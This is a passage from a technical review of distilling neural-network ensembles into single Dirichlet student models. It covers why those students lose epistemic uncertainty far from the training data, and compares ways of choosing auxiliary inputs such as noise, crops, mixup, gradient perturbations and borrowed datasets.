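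The architecture, starting weights and optimiser determine which of these students training produces, and none of them depends on how the ensemble behaves at $x = 5$. The ensemble's members can also vary freely away from their training data, but the ensemble samples many of the possible outputs there, while a student gives only one.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested whether missing transfer data fully explains why a student doesn't match its teacher. They used more data and counted how often the two chose the same class on test inputs. More data was enough in an easy case, where they trained a small network on 200 handwritten digits and distilled it into an identical network using hundreds of thousands of images of digits and letters. The two networks agreed on over 99% of test digits.

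On CIFAR-100, more varied data helped much less. A student distilled from a five-member ensemble agreed with the ensemble on 84.5% of test images after training on ordinary crops and flips. The best of many augmentation schemes raised this to only 86%. Adding noise images or OOD images to the transfer set made the student worse on every reported measure.

Stanton and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle is optimisation, since their students often failed to match the teacher even on the transfer set. In one test, teacher and student had the same architecture, so the student could in principle have matched the teacher exactly. They agreed on 79% of the transfer images after 300 epochs and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement came close to 100% only when the student's starting weights were partway to the teacher's final ones. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement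 between identical architectures always fell short of 100%.

These results give reason to doubt that auxiliary inputs produce a faithful copy, but they concern the predicted class on ordinary test images. Such images resemble the transfer set, so the loss constrains the student fairly well there. Neither study measured whether the student copied the teacher's disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, where the loss constrains the student least. Stanton and colleagues note that a broader transfer set does more to narrow down which student matches the teacher, but is harder to fit. This trade-off applies to any auxiliary set, and may be why auxiliary images made the students less accurate in the replication by Liiv and colleagues.

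### ReLU networks become certain along straight lines

A ReLU network computes a piecewise-linear function. It divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and within each region the logits are $z = Vx + a$ for a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$. This holds for fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, as well as average and max pooling.

Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $s$ moves it away from the origin along a ray. The ray cannot return to a convex region after leaving it, and there are only finitely many regions, so beyond some point it stays in one of them. There, the logit of class $k$ is $s\,\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. Each logit is then a straight line in $s$, and the gap between the one with the largest slope and every other logit grows without bound, so the softmax probability of that class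 approaches 1.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, made this a theorem. If no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows, then for almost every $x$ there is a class $k$ with

$$
\lim_{s\to\infty} \frac{e^{z_k(sx)}}{\sum_r e^{z_r(sx)}} = 1 .
$$

"Almost every" excludes only a set of directions with zero volume, such as those where two classes tie for the steepest slope. Two identical rows would keep the gap between two classes constant, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Dividing the logits by a temperature does not help, because a fixed divisor only slows the approach to the same limit.

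The softmax alone does not cause this error. Hein and colleagues also considered radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that fade with distance from the training points. Far from the data, all the logits go to zero and the prediction becomes nearly uniform. A Dirichlet student built this way would have every concentration close to 1 there, giving a nearly flat Dirichlet.

Their theorem concerns ordinary classifiers. Applying it to a distilled ensemble is an inference that they did not draw, but it takes only two steps. The Dirichlet student's average prediction $\hat\pi$ is a softmax of its logits, so along almost every ray it tends to full confidence in one class and its entropy tends to zero. The mutual information is that entropy minus the aleatoric part, which cannot be negative. Therefore

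$$
0 \;\le\; \mathcal{I} \;=\; H(\hat\pi) - \mathbb{E}[H(\pi)] \;\le\; H(\hat\pi) \;\to\; 0 .
$$

Far enough out, the student's epistemic uncertainty vanishes, whatever it learned near the data.

For example, suppose a student's three logits along some ray are $(2+0.5t,\; 1+0.1t,\; 0)$, where $t$ is the distance travelled. The entropy of its average prediction falls from 0.83 nats at $t=0$ to 0.05 at $t=10$. Subtracting $t$ from every logit gives a second student with the same average prediction, but its total concentration falls from 11.1 to 0.05 over the same range, as if it had learned that the ensemble's members disagree more at greater distances. The last column gives an ensemble of three ordinary networks with the first student's logits, but with the classes rotated so that each member puts nearly all its probability on a different class as $t$ grows. All values are in nats.

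| $t$ | Entropy of either student's average prediction | Epistemic, first student | Epistemic, second student | Epistemic, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.832 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.266 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.024 | 0.198 | 0.660 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.001 | 0.046 | 1.051 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 1.097 |

The same straight-line extrapolation raises the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty but lowers the students'. As the ensemble's members become certain of different classes, its epistemic uncertainty approaches $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$ nats, the maximum for three classes. A student has only one average prediction, so as that prediction becomes certain, the student's total uncertainty, including the epistemic part, approaches zero.

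The second student's epistemic uncertainty rises at first, as expected from training on a ring of auxiliary inputs, and then collapses. Beyond the outermost auxiliary points, the logits eventually become linear again and the bound applies. A ring of any finite size should therefore move the holes outward without removing them, at least in a ReLU network.

The collapse affects mutual information and entropy, but not every score. The second student's total concentration keeps falling, so a detector that flagged low concentrations would still catch these inputs. But this works only along rays where all the logits fall, and the loss does not ensure that they fall beyond the transfer set. Ryabinin and colleagues add 1 to every concentration in their training loss. If the student kept the 1 when making predictions, its output would approach the flat Dirichlet where all the logits fall, with 0.27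 nats of epistemic uncertainty for three classes.

### Whether real inputs get that far

Hein and colleagues tested their theorem by scaling up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. They then put the pixel values back into their valid range and counted how often confidence was still above 95%. They compared ordinary classifiers with classifiers also trained to make uniform predictions on noise images, including the most confidently classified variants they could find near each one. The noise images served much the same purpose as the ring, although these classifiers had no teacher.

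| Training data | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, noise-trained | Over 95% confident in valid range, ordinary | Over 95% confident in valid range, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.5 | $3.0\times10^{15}$ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The factors fit the idea that auxiliary inputs move the problem farther from the training data. The noise-trained network needed a larger factor on three of the four datasets, but a finite factor was always enough. On CIFAR-100, the median factor did not change.

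Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because each pixel has a minimum and a maximum brightness. A photograph may never reach the region where the logits change linearly. However, the ordinary networks remained over 95% confident on almost all the noise images after the pixels were clipped back into range, so overconfidence can also occur on valid images. These noise images are unusual, since multiplying uniform noise by 8 and clipping it sets nearly nine tenths of the values to the maximum, and they provide little evidence about photographs of unfamiliar objects. The theoretical limit matters more directly for measurements without a natural maximum, such as sensor readings or laboratory values.

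### Ensembles also level off

The three-member ensemble in the example keeps its uncertainty because each member favours a different class. Real members have no such arrangement. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a more general result for ensembles of ReLU classifiers. As one feature of the input grows without limit, the ensemble's uncertainty score converges to a fixed value. The result covers mutual information, the entropy of the average prediction, the variance of the members' predictions and the highest class probability. It requires that, in the region where the growing input ends up, every logit of every member depends on every feature. (In their single-network example, about 6% of the plotted points lay in a region that violated this condition.)

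The fixed value need not be zero. If every member has become certain of some class, the ensemble's mutual information is the entropy of their votes. Among five members, a three-to-two split gives 0.67 nats and a unanimous vote gives none. An ensemble's uncertainty estimate can therefore fall to zero far from the data too, wherever its members happen to extrapolate to the same class. If auxiliary inputs fall in such a region, the student will learn to copy that estimate.

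Ulmer and Cinà illustrated the theorem on two interleaved crescents of points. A single network had vast, open-ended areas of constant confidence. A plain ensemble, scored by the variance of its predictions, also had large areas of constant uncertainty. Such areas were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ, which they scored by mutual information. The comparison changes both the ensemble and the score, so it doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. They leave open how the limiting value depends on the members' diversity.

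The theorem rules out a score that keeps growing with distance, but a score that is constant far from the data would still detect OOD inputs if it were higher there than on familiar inputs. Their conclusion that these methods cannot reliably detect OOD inputs when the theorem's conditions hold therefore seems stronger than the theorem supports.

The bound on the student's mutual information suggests that switching to Dirichlet outputs, which Ulmer and Cinà also list as a possible way to improve detection, is not enough by itself. With exponentiated logits on top of a ReLU network, epistemic uncertainty still disappears along almost every ray. The student is also a single network, so it cannot show uncertainty through disagreement between members, as an ensemble sometimes can.

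### Members agree more on images they trained on

Even on the transfer set, the student may learn too little from its targets about how the ensemble members disagree. The basic method reuses the ensemble's training images as the transfer set. Each member has already fitted the labels of those images, so the members' predictions are more alike on them than on new images from the same source.

Penso, Achituve and Fetaya (2022), in *Functional Ensemble Distillation*, measured the gap with an ensemble of 120 networks. They drew the networks from an approximate probability distribution over weights, whereas most of the work described so far trained each network from its own random start. They measured agreement as the probability that two different networks predict the same class for an image. The STL-10 dataset has ten classes, with only 500 labelled training images each.

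| Agreement between members | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 98.2% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.5% | 72.0% |

On CIFAR-100, two members disagreed on 2.5% of training images and 28% of test images. Penso and colleagues expect this gap to have a larger effect for ordinary ensembles, because their own sampling method slightly increases diversity on the training set.

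They also ran an experiment that comes close to separating memorisation from other differences between training and test images. They split the training set into ten parts and trained 12 networks on each combination of nine parts, so every image was new to 12 of the 120 networks. On CIFAR-100, agreement was 94.1% across all the networks but 79.0% among the 12 that had not trained on the image. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 97.8% to 93.4%, but on STL-10 it rose from 89.5% to 91.9%. The 12 networks for a given image all trained on the same nine parts, which may make them more alike and hide some of the effect.

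A student can fit targets like these nearly perfectly by predicting a high total concentration for every input. If this understated uncertainty equally everywhere, the order of the uncertainty scores would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. The more serious problem is that the transfer set contains few examples from which the student could learn what makes the members disagree.

The random flips, shifts and rotations that Malinin and colleagues use don't solve this, because the targets still come from the unmodified images, where the ensemble members agreed most. Penso and colleagues instead ran their ensemble on blends of pairs of training images, a technique called mixup.

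In experiments by Penso and colleagues, the Dirichlet students almost completely lost the ensemble's disagreement about the predicted class. Agreement on test images was between 99.9% and 100% on all three datasets. It was just as high when they used a second dataset as auxiliary inputs, so a shortage of disagreement in the transfer set can't be the only cause of the loss, at least in their implementation.

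In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, Abbasi (2026) found a similar weakness. Abbasi distilled five networks that identify which of 102 web services an encrypted connection belongs to, and tested detection of connections to services absent from training. The original likelihood loss was unstable with so many classes, so Abbasi used the proxy Dirichlet of Ryabinin and colleagues.

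One detection score was the energy score, $\ln\sum_c e^{z_c}$. For a Dirichlet student with exponentiated logits, this is the logarithm of the total concentration, which encodes how closely the members agree. With this score, the Dirichlet student had an AUROC of 74.2, compared with 83.4 for mean distillation and 83.5 for the same small network trained directly on the labels. With the highest class probability as the score, its AUROC was 83.5, close to the 84.3 of mean distillation. Its average predictions were therefore about as useful as the other students', but its total concentration was a poor indicator of unfamiliar traffic.

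Abbasi's results for mean distillation suggest that targets from a well-fitted teacher can contain little information beyond the true labels. The ensemble was 96% accurate, and without temperature scaling its predictions were almost identical to the labels. A student trained on them was indistinguishable from one trained without a teacher. At a temperature of 4, the student's scores shifted measurably towards those of its own teacher, but the student became worse at detecting unknown services, with an energy-score AUROC of 80.9.

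### Too much uncertainty on unfamiliar photographs

All these causes can make a student too confident on unfamiliar inputs, but Malinin and colleagues' students for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet were more uncertain than their ensembles on OOD photographs. On CIFAR-10, adding auxiliary inputs raised the student's total and aleatoric uncertainty further. It also brought the shape of the student's epistemic uncertainty distribution closer to the ensemble's, but the values remained too high.

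The mean-distilled students learned from the same images but mostly had the opposite problem, so the excess probably comes from the Dirichlet and its loss.

The likelihood loss becomes very large if the student's Dirichlet assigns a density close to zero to even one member's prediction. Spreading density over regions that contain no predictions raises the loss much less, because it only leaves less density for the regions that do. When the Dirichlet cannot match the shape of the members' predictions, the fit with the lowest loss is therefore often a broad one.

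Two ensembles, each with ten members and two classes, show the effect. The table compares each ensemble's uncertainties, in nats, with those of the maximum-likelihood Dirichlet.

| Members' predictions | Source | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at (0.99, 0.01), one at (0.01, 0.99) | Ensemble | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| | Best Dirichlet | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Nine at (0.5, 0.5), one at (0.999, 0.001) | Ensemble | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
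| | Best Dirichlet | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

In the first ensemble, the one member that disagrees pulls the Dirichlet's average for the favoured class down from 0.89 to 0.77, because the likelihood matches average logarithms and the logarithm of that member's 0.01 is very negative. Total uncertainty rises by more than half, and nearly all the increase is aleatoric. In the second, one very confident member more than doubles the epistemic uncertainty, even though the other nine agree exactly. The student's error depends on how the members' predictions are arranged, and it can affect either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

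The misfit can also make the members appear to agree more than they do. Penso and colleagues fitted a Dirichlet separately to the 120 predictions for each test image, without a student, and drew new predictions from it. Agreement on the predicted class rose from 87.9% to 91.0% on STL-10, from 86.1% to 90.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.0% to 77.1% on CIFAR-100. This seems to conflict with the 2019 result, but the two studies used different images and measures. Malinin and colleagues found the excess on OOD images, where the members' predictions are probably more scattered, and measured entropies instead of predicted classes. The best-fitting Dirichlet explains only three to five percentage points of lost disagreement, but agreement in Penso and colleagues' students was near 100%, so most of that loss must have arisen in training.

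Excess uncertainty on OOD images need not hurt detection, and can even help by moving their scores further from those of ordinary images. The CIFAR-10 student without auxiliary inputs still scored lower on detection than its ensemble, likely in part because it also assigned high uncertainty to more of the ordinary test images, making their scores overlap with those of the OOD images. The excess would directly affect a practitioner who needs the actual amount of uncertainty, for example to decide when to hand a case to a person.

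Auxiliary inputs do not correct this misfit, because they add more predictions that a Dirichlet fits badly. Malinin and colleagues suggest replacing the Dirichlet with a more flexible distribution, such as a mixture of several Dirichlets or a logistic-normal distribution, which is a normal distribution over logits passed through a softmax.

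## How auxiliary inputs are chosen

What a student model learns from auxiliary inputs depends on where those inputs lie relative to the training data. A ring of points can surround two-dimensional data. Photographs have too many dimensions for this, so researchers have also tried noise, image crops, blended images, inputs altered by gradient steps, and images from other datasets.

### Sampling the whole input space

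When inputs have only two or three dimensions, one can simply sample everywhere. *Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues, 2015) did this with 20 training points in a plane, ten from each of two classes. The teacher was a collection of about 1,000 small networks, drawn from an approximate probability distribution over the weights. The student network trained on the teacher's predictions at random points in the square between −10 and 10 on both axes. The algorithm needs no stored transfer set because it draws fresh points at each training step. Each step uses the most recently drawn teacher network, so the student gradually learns the average over all the teacher networks.

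The table gives the KL divergence between each model and a reference distribution, computed over a grid of points. The reference distribution comes from a slower, more exact sampling method.

| Model | Parameters | Divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 40 | 0.246 |
| Student, one hidden layer of 10 units | 40 | 0.031 |
| Student, one hidden layer of 100 units | 400 | 0.014 |
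| Student, two hidden layers of 10 units | 140 | 0.009 |
| Teacher | 40,000 | 0.007 |

All three students trained on points from the whole square, so gaps in coverage can't explain the differences between them. The smallest student had the same architecture as one teacher network, but the average of many networks is a more complicated function than any single network. Adding a second layer helped more than widening the first, and took about a third as many parameters. Full coverage is therefore not enough if the student is too small to fit its training targets.

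These students learned only the teacher's average prediction, so this is mean distillation. The grid presumably covered the same square as the training points, in which case the figures don't show what happens outside it. Korattikara and colleagues note that the choice of student inputs determines where the student will be accurate.

The number of points needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dividing each axis into ten intervals and placing one point in every cell takes 100 points in two dimensions, a million in six, and $10^{3072}$ in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image. Even with only two intervals per axis, dark and bright, the number of cells for a CIFAR image has 925 digits.

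Choosing pixel values at random doesn't cover the space of possible images. If every pixel value is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the average brightness of the image almost always falls between 0.48 and 0.52, because high and low values balance out over thousands of pixels. The sampled images all look like television static. None are dark or smooth, and none resemble a photograph, although such images are also in the space being sampled.

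Methods for images therefore start from real ones. They either change the training images or take images from another dataset.

### Noise, crops and mirror images

For handwritten digits, Korattikara and colleagues added Gaussian noise to randomly chosen training images and trained the student on the teacher's predictions for these noisy images. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, about an eighth of the gap between neighbouring brightness levels.

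The student misclassified 1.31% of test digits, compared with 1.27% for the teacher and 1.54% for an ordinary network. On the log-likelihood of the correct labels, which also depends on the quality of the predicted probabilities, the student achieved 57% of the teacher's improvement over the ordinary network. But with such faint noise, the student's inputs stay very close to the training images. That was evidently enough for ordinary test digits, but there is little reason to expect it to help with unfamiliar inputs. Korattikara and colleagues mention elastic distortions of the digits as future work.

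Crops and mirror images move further from the original but still look like photographs. Malinin and colleagues trained their students on similar copies, but used the ensemble's predictions on the originals as targets. Englesson and Azizpour (2019), in *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation*, instead ran the teacher on each transformed image and used that prediction as the target. If cropping out most of a dog makes the ensemble members disagree, the student learns that disagreement.

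Under standard distillation, Englesson and Azizpour's CIFAR-10 student was about as good as the ensemble on ordinary test images but more confident than it on house numbers. Relabelling the transformed images noticeably improved the student's entropies on house numbers, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. They show this only in histograms, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. The gain is also in total uncertainty, since the student learned the ensemble's average prediction.

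They found that aggressive transformations, which usually harm ordinary training, helped the student. A likely reason is that a severe crop can make the true label wrong, whereas the teacher's prediction on the crop is by definition the right target for imitation. (For language models, paraphrased questions can play a similar part.)

Relabelling new crops has the drawback of adding computation during training. Englesson and Azizpour trained their CIFAR students for 2,500 epochs, and each teacher was an ensemble of 15 networks. If every epoch uses new crops, relabelling them takes 37,500 forward passes per training image, whereas computing and storing the teacher's predictions on the original images takes 15 per image.

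### Blends of training images

Mixup makes a new input from two training inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ by taking a weighted average,

$$
\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j ,
$$

with a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In its original use, for training classifiers, mixup also averages the two labels. Distillation doesn't need this, because the ensemble can label the blend. Penso and colleagues drew $\lambda$ from a Beta distribution with parameter 0.2, which favours values near 0 and 1. About two thirds of their blends are therefore at least 90% one image.

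Even with such mild blending, the networks agreed less on blends than on training images, though more than on test images, for all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, two of their 120 networks predicted the same class for 88.6% of blends, nine percentage points less than for training images.

Penso and colleagues compared three transfer sets, using the same teacher and the same kind of student for each. The student takes random noise as an extra input, and each draw of the noise produces one simulated member's prediction. The held-out images come from the original dataset, but the ensemble had not trained on them. Each cell gives test accuracy, then agreement between simulated members, both in percent.

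| Transfer set | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 65.1 / 97.2 | 92.6 / 99.2 | 68.3 / 97.6 |
| Held-out images | 53.3 / 94.1 | 82.6 / 83.6 | 54.1 / 87.2 |
| Mixup blends | 80.9 / 97.2 | 93.7 / 93.7 | 74.6 / 88.2 |
| (Ensemble itself) | 81.8 / 87.9 | 94.4 / 86.1 | 77.8 / 72.0 |

Mixup gave the most accurate student on all three datasets. The held-out images gave agreement closest to the ensemble's, but there were only 1,000 of them for STL-10 and 10,000 for each CIFAR dataset, and accuracy suffered.

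The two benefits of mixup seem to have different causes. On STL-10, it raised accuracy by almost 16 points but left agreement unchanged, so the student didn't improve by learning more about the members' disagreement. The number of images may explain much of that gain, since Penso and colleagues made 100,000 blends from 4,000 training images. On CIFAR-100, agreement fell by more than nine points, so the student did learn some of the ensemble's diversity.

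In Penso and colleagues' ten-part ensemble, every image is new to 12 of the 120 networks, so the whole training set can serve as held-out data. Even without the shortage of images, accuracy was lower with held-out predictions than with mixup, at 62.9% against 77.3% on STL-10 and 67.7% against 75.0% on CIFAR-100. The held-out predictions again gave agreement closer to the ensemble's. Penso and colleagues suggest blending held-out images to get both advantages, but they didn't test this.

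For the Dirichlet student, adding auxiliary inputs raised accuracy on STL-10 but lowered it on CIFAR-100. On STL-10, accuracy was about 73% with training images alone, 78.4% with mixup and 80.8% with the dataset's unlabelled photographs. On CIFAR-100, it was 71.2% with training images alone, 68.8% with mixup and 70.7% with CIFAR-10 images. Real photographs gave higher accuracy than mixup on both datasets.

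Penso and colleagues also tried images from a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce images resembling its training data. They report that student models trained on these images did not transfer well to real ones, but give no numbers.

Mixup is also limited geometrically, because every blend lies on the straight line between two training inputs. On the spiral data, blends would fill the gaps between the arms but could never reach the ring outside them. A blend of two photographs looks like a faint double exposure, which is only one of the ways an image can be unfamiliar.

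### Perturbations that make the members disagree

Noise, crops and blends change an image without regard to how the ensemble will respond. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, used the ensemble's own gradients to find changes that shift its predictions. For each training image $x$, they choose one member $r$ at random and draw a vector $w$ with a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class. The perturbed image is

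$$
\tilde{x} = x + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_x\big(w^\top \pi^{(r)}(x)\big)}{\big\lVert \nabla_x\big(w^\top \pi^{(r)}(x)\big)\big\rVert_2},
$$

where $\pi^{(r)}(x)$ is the member's prediction, softened by a temperature in some of the experiments. The gradient is the direction in which the weighted sum of class probabilities rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the length of the step. All members then predict on $\tilde{x}$, and the student learns those predictions. It also keeps a small loss term for the true label of the original image.

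The gradient step increases disagreement between ensemble members indirectly. It pushes one member's prediction in a random direction, and the other members' predictions change by different amounts. Using a single member avoids computing a gradient for every member. To test the method, Nam and colleagues measured the average KL divergence between members on CIFAR-10 training images. Gradient steps increased it drastically, while Gaussian noise had no visible effect.

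Noise has so little effect because the input has so many dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, a random step has a component of only about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 1/55, of its length along any particular direction. To first order, a step along the gradient therefore changes the weighted sum about 55 times as much as a random step of equal length. Nam and colleagues make the related argument that images occupy a small part of pixel space, and that most random directions lead straight out of it without providing the student any useful information.

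They also argue that training on perturbed images approximately matches the networks' derivatives, because a student and teacher that match both at $x$ and at a nearby point must have similar slopes in the direction between the two. In their measurements, the student's derivatives did resemble the teacher's more closely after training with gradient steps.

The student in these experiments was a BatchEnsemble, a network whose parts share most of their weights. Each part learned the predictions of one network in the teacher. The table gives CIFAR-100 results for a teacher of four large networks. Negative log-likelihood is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct class. The last column is the number of independent networks needed to match that likelihood.

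| Student's training images | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Equivalent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80.5% | 0.744 | 1.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.4% | 0.761 | 1.4 |
| Gradient steps | 81.9% | 0.674 | 3.3 |
| (Ensemble itself) | 82.5% | 0.661 | 4 |

The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy stayed the same and the number of equivalent networks rose from 2.0 to 2.5. On images of house numbers, the CIFAR-100 student's average entropy was 2.07 nats, close to the ensemble's 2.09. This is evidence only about total uncertainty on one unfamiliar dataset, because Nam and colleagues did not report mutual information or an AUROC there.

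Their results on photographs with added corruption, such as blur or noise, were mixed. The CIFAR-100 student nearly matched the ensemble's likelihood. The CIFAR-10 student's likelihood improved a little, but its accuracy fell from 72.7% to 70.5%.

Nam and colleagues conclude that perturbations which increase diversity without preserving accuracy can harm the student. When they replaced the random weights with the true class, so that each step increased the classification error, the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.3%, compared with 94.0% for a student trained on unchanged images.

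Penso and colleagues ran the method with their own 120-member ensemble and found no advantage over Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-100 the student was 71.9% accurate with gradient steps and 72.4% with noise, and agreement between its parts was 87.9% and 86.0%, within the variation between runs. Accuracy on the other two datasets was also slightly higher with noise. Memory limits restricted their student to eight parts, and they used a different architecture, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the gain depends on the set-up. They also object to the extra computation, because the method needs new gradients at every training step.

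The step length $\eta$ was 1/255 throughout. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of this length is equivalent to changing a single value by one brightness level. The perturbed images therefore look identical to the training images. The student learns from them how the members' predictions vary around each image, so any benefit on house numbers has to come from extrapolation.

### Points at the edge of the data

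Another group of methods places inputs just outside the training data, based on the assumption that high uncertainty there will extend to inputs farther away. These methods have no teacher and instead train the network towards a fixed, wide distribution at these points. An ensemble could also label the same points, since the way they are chosen doesn't depend on the training target.

Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) note in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* that sampling "everything except the training distribution" is ill-defined, because no uniform distribution exists over an unbounded space. They instead add Gaussian noise to each training input and use the noisy copies as stand-ins for out-of-distribution inputs. They hypothesize that encouraging high uncertainty near the boundary of the data is enough.

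One experiment tested this method on predicting flight delays from eight variables. A Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over some of its weights, was first trained on ten labelled flights. Each later round added ten more, chosen because they were expected to be the most informative. When trained with the noisy inputs, the network assigned much higher probability to the delays in the test set. Without them, its test likelihood got steadily worse as it overfitted the few labels. The method worked across a wide range of noise sizes.

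When Hafner and colleagues trained on all 700,000 flights, the noisy inputs did not change the likelihood and slightly increased the prediction error, from 24.59 to 24.71 minutes. The test flights followed soon after the training flights, so with that much data few were unfamiliar. Noisy inputs seem to matter mainly when the training data leave large gaps.

Whether uncertainty spreads outward from the edge depends on the model. In the Bayesian network, the predicted mean is a weighted sum of features, $\theta^\top\varphi(x)$, where the weights $\theta$ are uncertain and have covariance $\Sigma$. The variance of the mean is therefore $\varphi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\varphi(x)$. The hidden layers use a variant of ReLU, so far from the data the features grow linearly along almost every ray and the variance grows with the square of the distance, which fits the hypothesis. In a Dirichlet student with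 ReLU layers, epistemic uncertainty instead eventually falls to zero along almost every ray. Edge points that work for one model may therefore not be enough for the other.

Noise has another weakness in few dimensions, where most noisy copies land among the data instead of beyond its edge. Suppose the training inputs fill a unit interval evenly and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Only 8% of the copies fall outside the interval. If the inputs fill an eight-dimensional unit cube, about half the copies fall outside, because a copy needs to leave the range on only one axis. In 3,072 dimensions, virtually all copies fall outside, but mostly in directions in which photographs never vary.

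Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, also planned to use noise at first, but found in low dimensions that the points were not reliably out-of-distribution and made the network too uncertain where it had data. They instead fit a density model to the training inputs, usually a mixture of Gaussian distributions. Each auxiliary input, which they call a pseudo-input, starts at a location drawn from the data and takes up to five gradient steps in the direction that lowers the estimated density. All of this can happen before the network is trained.

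For example, if the density is a one-dimensional standard normal and each step descends its logarithm with a step size of 0.4, every step multiplies the point's position by 1.4. A point that starts at 1 reaches 5.4 after five steps, far into the tail. With two clusters of data, a point on the inner side of one cluster moves into the gap between them, which may be where uncertainty is needed. But a point can also get stuck in a shallow dip in the density inside the data. Segonne and colleagues acknowledge this risk and use smooth density estimates to reduce it.

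They compared pseudo-inputs near the data with points much further out, made by adding noise with a standard deviation of 15 to standardised inputs. The table shows how far the network's uncertainty on OOD inputs was from the intended distribution, so lower values are better.

| Pseudo-inputs | Power plant output (4 input variables) | White wine quality (11 input variables) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.655 | 1.719 |
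| Near the data | 0.019 | 0.072 |
| Far from the data | 0.023 | 0.941 |

Both placements worked with four variables, but with 11, the distant points removed less than half of the error. They lie about 50 standard deviations from the data on average, which leaves a wide unconstrained region in between. The same number of points also covers an 11-dimensional shell much more thinly than a four-dimensional one. The comparison covers only two datasets, but it supports placing points close to the data when the space has too many dimensions to cover.

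The descent steps helped less consistently. Segonne and colleagues compared three versions on 12 regression datasets: the full method, the same starting points without descent, and Gaussian noise. They scored each version by a lower bound on the likelihood of the data. The full method beat Gaussian noise on eight datasets but was the best of the three on only five. On a dataset of 308 yacht measurements, it scored −17.6, compared with −0.5 for Gaussian noise and 1.0 for training without pseudo-inputs. The density estimate may have been poor with so few measurements.

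Segonne and colleagues name the dependence on a density estimate as the main limitation, which is serious for photographs because their density is hard to estimate. For images, they therefore move the procedure into the latent space of a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. The data are much easier to surround in this space because it has only a few dimensions, rather than 3,072.

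But compression can put unfamiliar inputs in the same region as the training data. An autoencoder trained on pictures of clothing at first compressed handwritten digits to the same region as the clothing, where the model was certain. The digits moved to the uncertain region only after Segonne and colleagues retrained the compression step on them. A system that has to assess each input in a single pass can't do this retraining.

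### Borrowed and generated data

Auxiliary inputs can come from a second dataset of real images, such as the CIFAR sets in the 2019 experiments. This avoids the geometric difficulty of working out where unfamiliar photographs lie in pixel space, because the second dataset already contains such photographs.

Englesson and Azizpour distinguish between natural and unnatural OOD inputs. Natural ones come from the same general source as the training data but belong to none of its classes, such as a picture of a car given to a classifier of cats and dogs. Unnatural ones come from the rest of the input space and include images that an attacker has altered to fool the network. Borrowed photographs are natural OOD inputs. Training on them does not directly constrain the network's predictions on unnatural inputs, or on natural inputs that differ from both datasets. For example, a student with CIFAR-100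 as its auxiliary set has trained on many small pictures of objects, but not on X-rays, scanned pages or the output of a broken camera.

By contrast, methods that modify the training images constrain the student only near those images, leaving it to extrapolate across the large regions that contain other kinds of photographs. These methods could be combined with borrowing images from another dataset, for example by blending images from both datasets or taking gradient steps from the borrowed images.

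Borrowing auxiliary inputs from another dataset also requires that a suitable dataset be available. Penso and colleagues point to medical images, which need expensive equipment and which hospitals rarely share for privacy reasons, and to ancient texts, few of which exist in digital form. Training data are also scarce in these fields, and uncertainty estimates are most useful there.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a method that simulates distribution shifts by drawing many subsamples from the training set, each with a somewhat different mix of inputs. A penalty during training discourages results that vary between the subsamples. The method needs no outside data and can prepare a model for changed proportions of familiar inputs. But because every subsample consists of training points, it adds nothing in regions that the training set leaves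 empty.

*Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) uses an artificial OOD set to combine several uncertainty scores, including an ensemble's mutual information. It uses the set to determine whether high values of each score indicate familiar or unfamiliar inputs, and bases each score's weight in the total on its AUROC on the set. This use of auxiliary inputs takes much less computation than distillation. However, the weights depend on the set, so a score that separates the artificial inputs well may get too much weight when real OOD inputs look different.

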